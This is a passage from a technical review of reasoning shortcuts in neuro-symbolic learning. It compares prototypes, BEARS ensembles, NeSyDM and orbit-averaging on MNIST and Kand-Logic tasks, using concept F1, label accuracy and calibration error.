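| Pretraining, separate networks | 91 / 80 | 90 / 76 | 90 / 74 |
| Prototypes | 94 / 99 | 92 / 88 | 90 / 78 |

Most of the improvement in concept F1 comes from the separate networks, which raise it by 33 or 34 points when combined with pretraining. Prototypes then add at most 3. Altered copies of nine simple shapes seem to be enough for an ordinary network, perhaps because red squares all look much alike. Handwritten digits vary more, so one example represents its class less well.

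The paper's introduction highlights DPL's rise in concept F1 from 25 to 94 on this task. The DPL models at the starting point had a label F1 of 33 and 50% accuracy, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. They had not learned the task at all, so this was not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense. In rsbench, DPL reached a label F1 of 87 with the same concept F1 of 25, which would have been a better example of a shortcut to remove.

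Prototypes improve the labels more than the concepts. In DPL, they raise label F1 by 19 points and concept F1 by 3. These figures are odd because each input has 18 concepts. If 6% of the concepts were wrong at random, only about a third of the inputs would have no concept errors, and a label F1 of 99 would be very unlikely (author's calculation).

One possible reason is that the detector sometimes lists the objects in a different order from the annotations. Correct readings would then count as errors, but the label would stay right because the rule ignores order. In that case, a perfect model would score about 94, and pretrained DPL, whose concept accuracy is 2 points below that of prototypes, would have a real error in roughly 30% of its inputs, which could easily explain its 19% of wrong labels (author's calculation). Comparing the detector's order with that of the annotations would test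 this.

### Concepts without a labelled example

Prototypical models can run without a labelled example of every concept if at least two values in each group have labels, for example two of the three colours. The model places the missing prototype near the average of the known ones, with a random offset small enough to keep it among them in 99% of cases. The table shows how missing labels affect concept F1 on Kand-Logic. When two values are missing, they are one shape and one colour.

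| Values without a label | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 ± 0 | 92 ± 2 | 90 ± 1 |
| 1 | 65 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 | 64 ± 2 |
| 2 | 42 ± 2 | 55 ± 4 | 41 ± 2 |

A model that read every labelled shape and colour correctly and never used the unlabelled ones would have a concept F1 of about 77 with one value missing and between 53 and 56 with two (author's calculation, assuming that the score averages over the six shapes and colours and that all are equally common). SL is close to these figures, and DPL and LTN are below them, so there is no sign that the rules helped the models find the missing values.

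In principle, the rules should have been enough to make the intended mapping the only one that fits all the labels (author's calculation). Suppose yellow has no label and the model classifies it as red. An input might have one red, one yellow and one blue object in its first image, and two red objects and a blue one in each of the other two. The colour cases differ, so the label is "no" if the shapes don't match either. But the model detects two red objects and a blue one in every image and predicts "yes". Training examples like this rule out the error. As with C on MNIST-EvenOdd, a unique optimum did not ensure that training reached it.

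The random offset may be part of the reason. The paper's text describes it as an initial position, but the printed algorithm draws a new one in every training episode. If the code does the same, the network is trained to match yellow objects to a target that changes each episode (author's inference).

On MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling just two digits produced better concepts than no mitigation, and labelling more digits raised the scores further. The size of the offset mattered most when four digits were unlabelled, and in that case prototypes placed near the known ones worked best.

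### BEARS: lower confidence instead of correct concepts

Marconato and colleagues designed BEARS (BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts) on the assumption that some shortcuts will remain. They want the model to be confident about the concepts that the training labels determine and uncertain about the others. A car that cannot tell pedestrians from red lights should give each a probability of one half, while remaining sure about green lights. Its decisions would still be correct, and a user would know which concepts not to reuse.

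To get there, BEARS trains an ensemble of several concept extractors. Each must predict the labels well, but the training also rewards it for disagreeing with the others about the concepts. If one extractor reads both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" and another reads both as "pedestrian", their average is uncertain exactly where they conflict. For an ensemble of $K$ extractors with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

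$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) + H(p_i) \right].$$

The first part measures how much each extractor differs from the average, and the second measures each extractor's own uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble can reach the highest uncertainty compatible with correct labels, under the same two assumptions as the counting theorem, invertibility and determinism.

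How useful an ideal BEARS model would be depends on the task. On MNIST-Half, it would be certain about 0 and 1. The digits 2, 3 and 4 have three possible readings each, so it would give the correct one a probability of one third. On MNIST-EvenOdd, every digit has six possible readings, so it would give the correct one a probability of one sixth (author's calculation). The MNIST-EvenOdd probabilities would reflect the uncertainty accurately, but users could not trust the model's reading of any digit.

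In tests on four data sets, including a driving task, BEARS made the concept confidence of three neuro-symbolic frameworks more accurate without using concept labels, and it outperformed existing methods for calibrating uncertainty. BEARS does not correct concepts itself, but its uncertainty estimates also helped identify which concepts to annotate, which can reduce the annotation needed for concept supervision.

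### Models that let concepts depend on each other

An ensemble is one way to avoid the independence assumption, under which a model predicts each concept separately. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) proves that models that make this assumption can be aware of their shortcuts only in very limited settings. More expressive models can be aware of theirs, but this depends heavily on the network's design.

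*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents a single model of this kind, NeSyDM. It starts with all concepts hidden and reveals a few at a time, based on those already revealed. For example, if two bits must differ but nothing shows which one is 1, NeSyDM can reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then set the second to the opposite value. A model with independent bits cannot represent this choice, just as it could not mix the readings 3 + 7 and 8 + 2.

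Training uses only the labels and the rules. Since the true concepts are unknown, the model draws candidate concepts that produce the correct label, hides some of them and learns to recover the hidden ones. A second training term rewards correct labels, much as in DPL, and a third keeps the candidates varied. Van Krieken and colleagues report that NeSyDM was the most accurate neuro-symbolic predictor on their benchmarks and was well calibrated on the rsbench tasks.

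### BEARS, NeSyDM and a symmetry-based method compared

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, compared several of these methods on small MNIST tasks modelled on rsbench. In the main task, the input is one digit from 0 to 5. The label is 0 for the digit 0, 1 for the digits 1 and 2, and 2 for the digits 3, 4 and 5. The label therefore determines the digit only when the digit is 0.

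Orbit-averaging takes a trained model and averages its predictions over all renamings of the digits that leave the labels unchanged. If 1 and 2 are interchangeable and the model gives 98% to 1 and 2% to 2, the averaged prediction is 50% for each. It needs no extra training, but someone has to work out the permitted renamings from the rules.

The comparison uses expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so zero is best. None of the methods was trained on concept labels, but they used the rules differently.

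| Method | How it uses the rules | Models trained | Label accuracy | ECE on the ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Label loss only | 1 | 99.6 | 58.8 ± 10.9 |
| Orbit-averaging | Also receives the permitted renamings | 1 | 99.6 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss with uniform targets | Also receives the groups of confusable digits | 1 | 99.5 | 5.4 ± 3.4 |
| NeSyDM, same training time | Label loss only | 1 | 99.3 | 4.9 ± 2.8 |
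| NeSyDM, ten times the training | Label loss only | 1 | 99.7 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
| BEARS, best setting | Label loss only | 5 | 99.7 | 10.2 ± 6.3 |
| BEARS, strong push for disagreement | Label loss only | 5 | 67.8 | 18.5 ± 9.3 |

Every method improved greatly on the standard model, but the ranking partly reflects the information each one was given. Orbit-averaging and the loss with uniform targets use advance information about which digits are ambiguous, whereas BEARS and NeSyDM have to learn this in training. The BEARS figures also come from Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's own variant, so they are weak evidence of how well the original performs.

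A model can have low calibration error and still predict the wrong concepts. If all the ambiguous digits are equally common, a model that divides its confidence evenly within each group is correct on only 40% of them (author's calculation). The standard model is no more accurate on average, but it assigns nearly full confidence to its answers. A score like concept F1 would therefore reflect almost none of what these methods achieve, and ECE alone would not show that the digits remain unidentified.

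A model can even score well on ECE without learning anything. In a second task, the label is the XOR of whether each of two digits is odd. The loss with uniform targets made an independent model predict 50% for every bit. Its ECE was 1.6, almost as good as the 1.3 for orbit-averaging, but its label accuracy was 50%, which is chance. NeSyDM had an ECE of 6.0 on this task and failed to learn the labels on 2 of 20 seeds.

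ECE can also be too harsh on a model that is close to undecided. On the XOR task, an ordinary ensemble of 20 models had an ECE of 53, although 55% of the individual models had learned the wrong convention and 45% the right one. If 11 models are wrong and 9 are right, their average picks the wrong bit every time with about 55% confidence, which gives an ECE of about 55 (author's calculation). Calibration results for shortcuts should therefore be reported with label accuracy and the actual probabilities.

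### Models that also learn the rules

All the methods so far are given fixed rules for getting from concepts to labels. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn this step as well as the concepts. It derives conditions under which the training data determine both, and finds that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions in practice, even when several mitigations are combined.

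Full digit addition shows why this setting is harder. With fixed rules and a shared network, only the intended mapping fits all 100 pairs. If the model can also learn the addition table, it can rename the ten digits in any way and learn a table that matches. This gives at least 10! = 3,628,800 solutions that predict every label correctly (author's calculation). When all digits are equally common, R and H do not distinguish between these solutions, because each one keeps the digits distinct and uses them equally often. Identifying the intended solution would require a labelled example for each of nine digits. The tenth then follows by elimination, as long as the model keeps all ten distinct.
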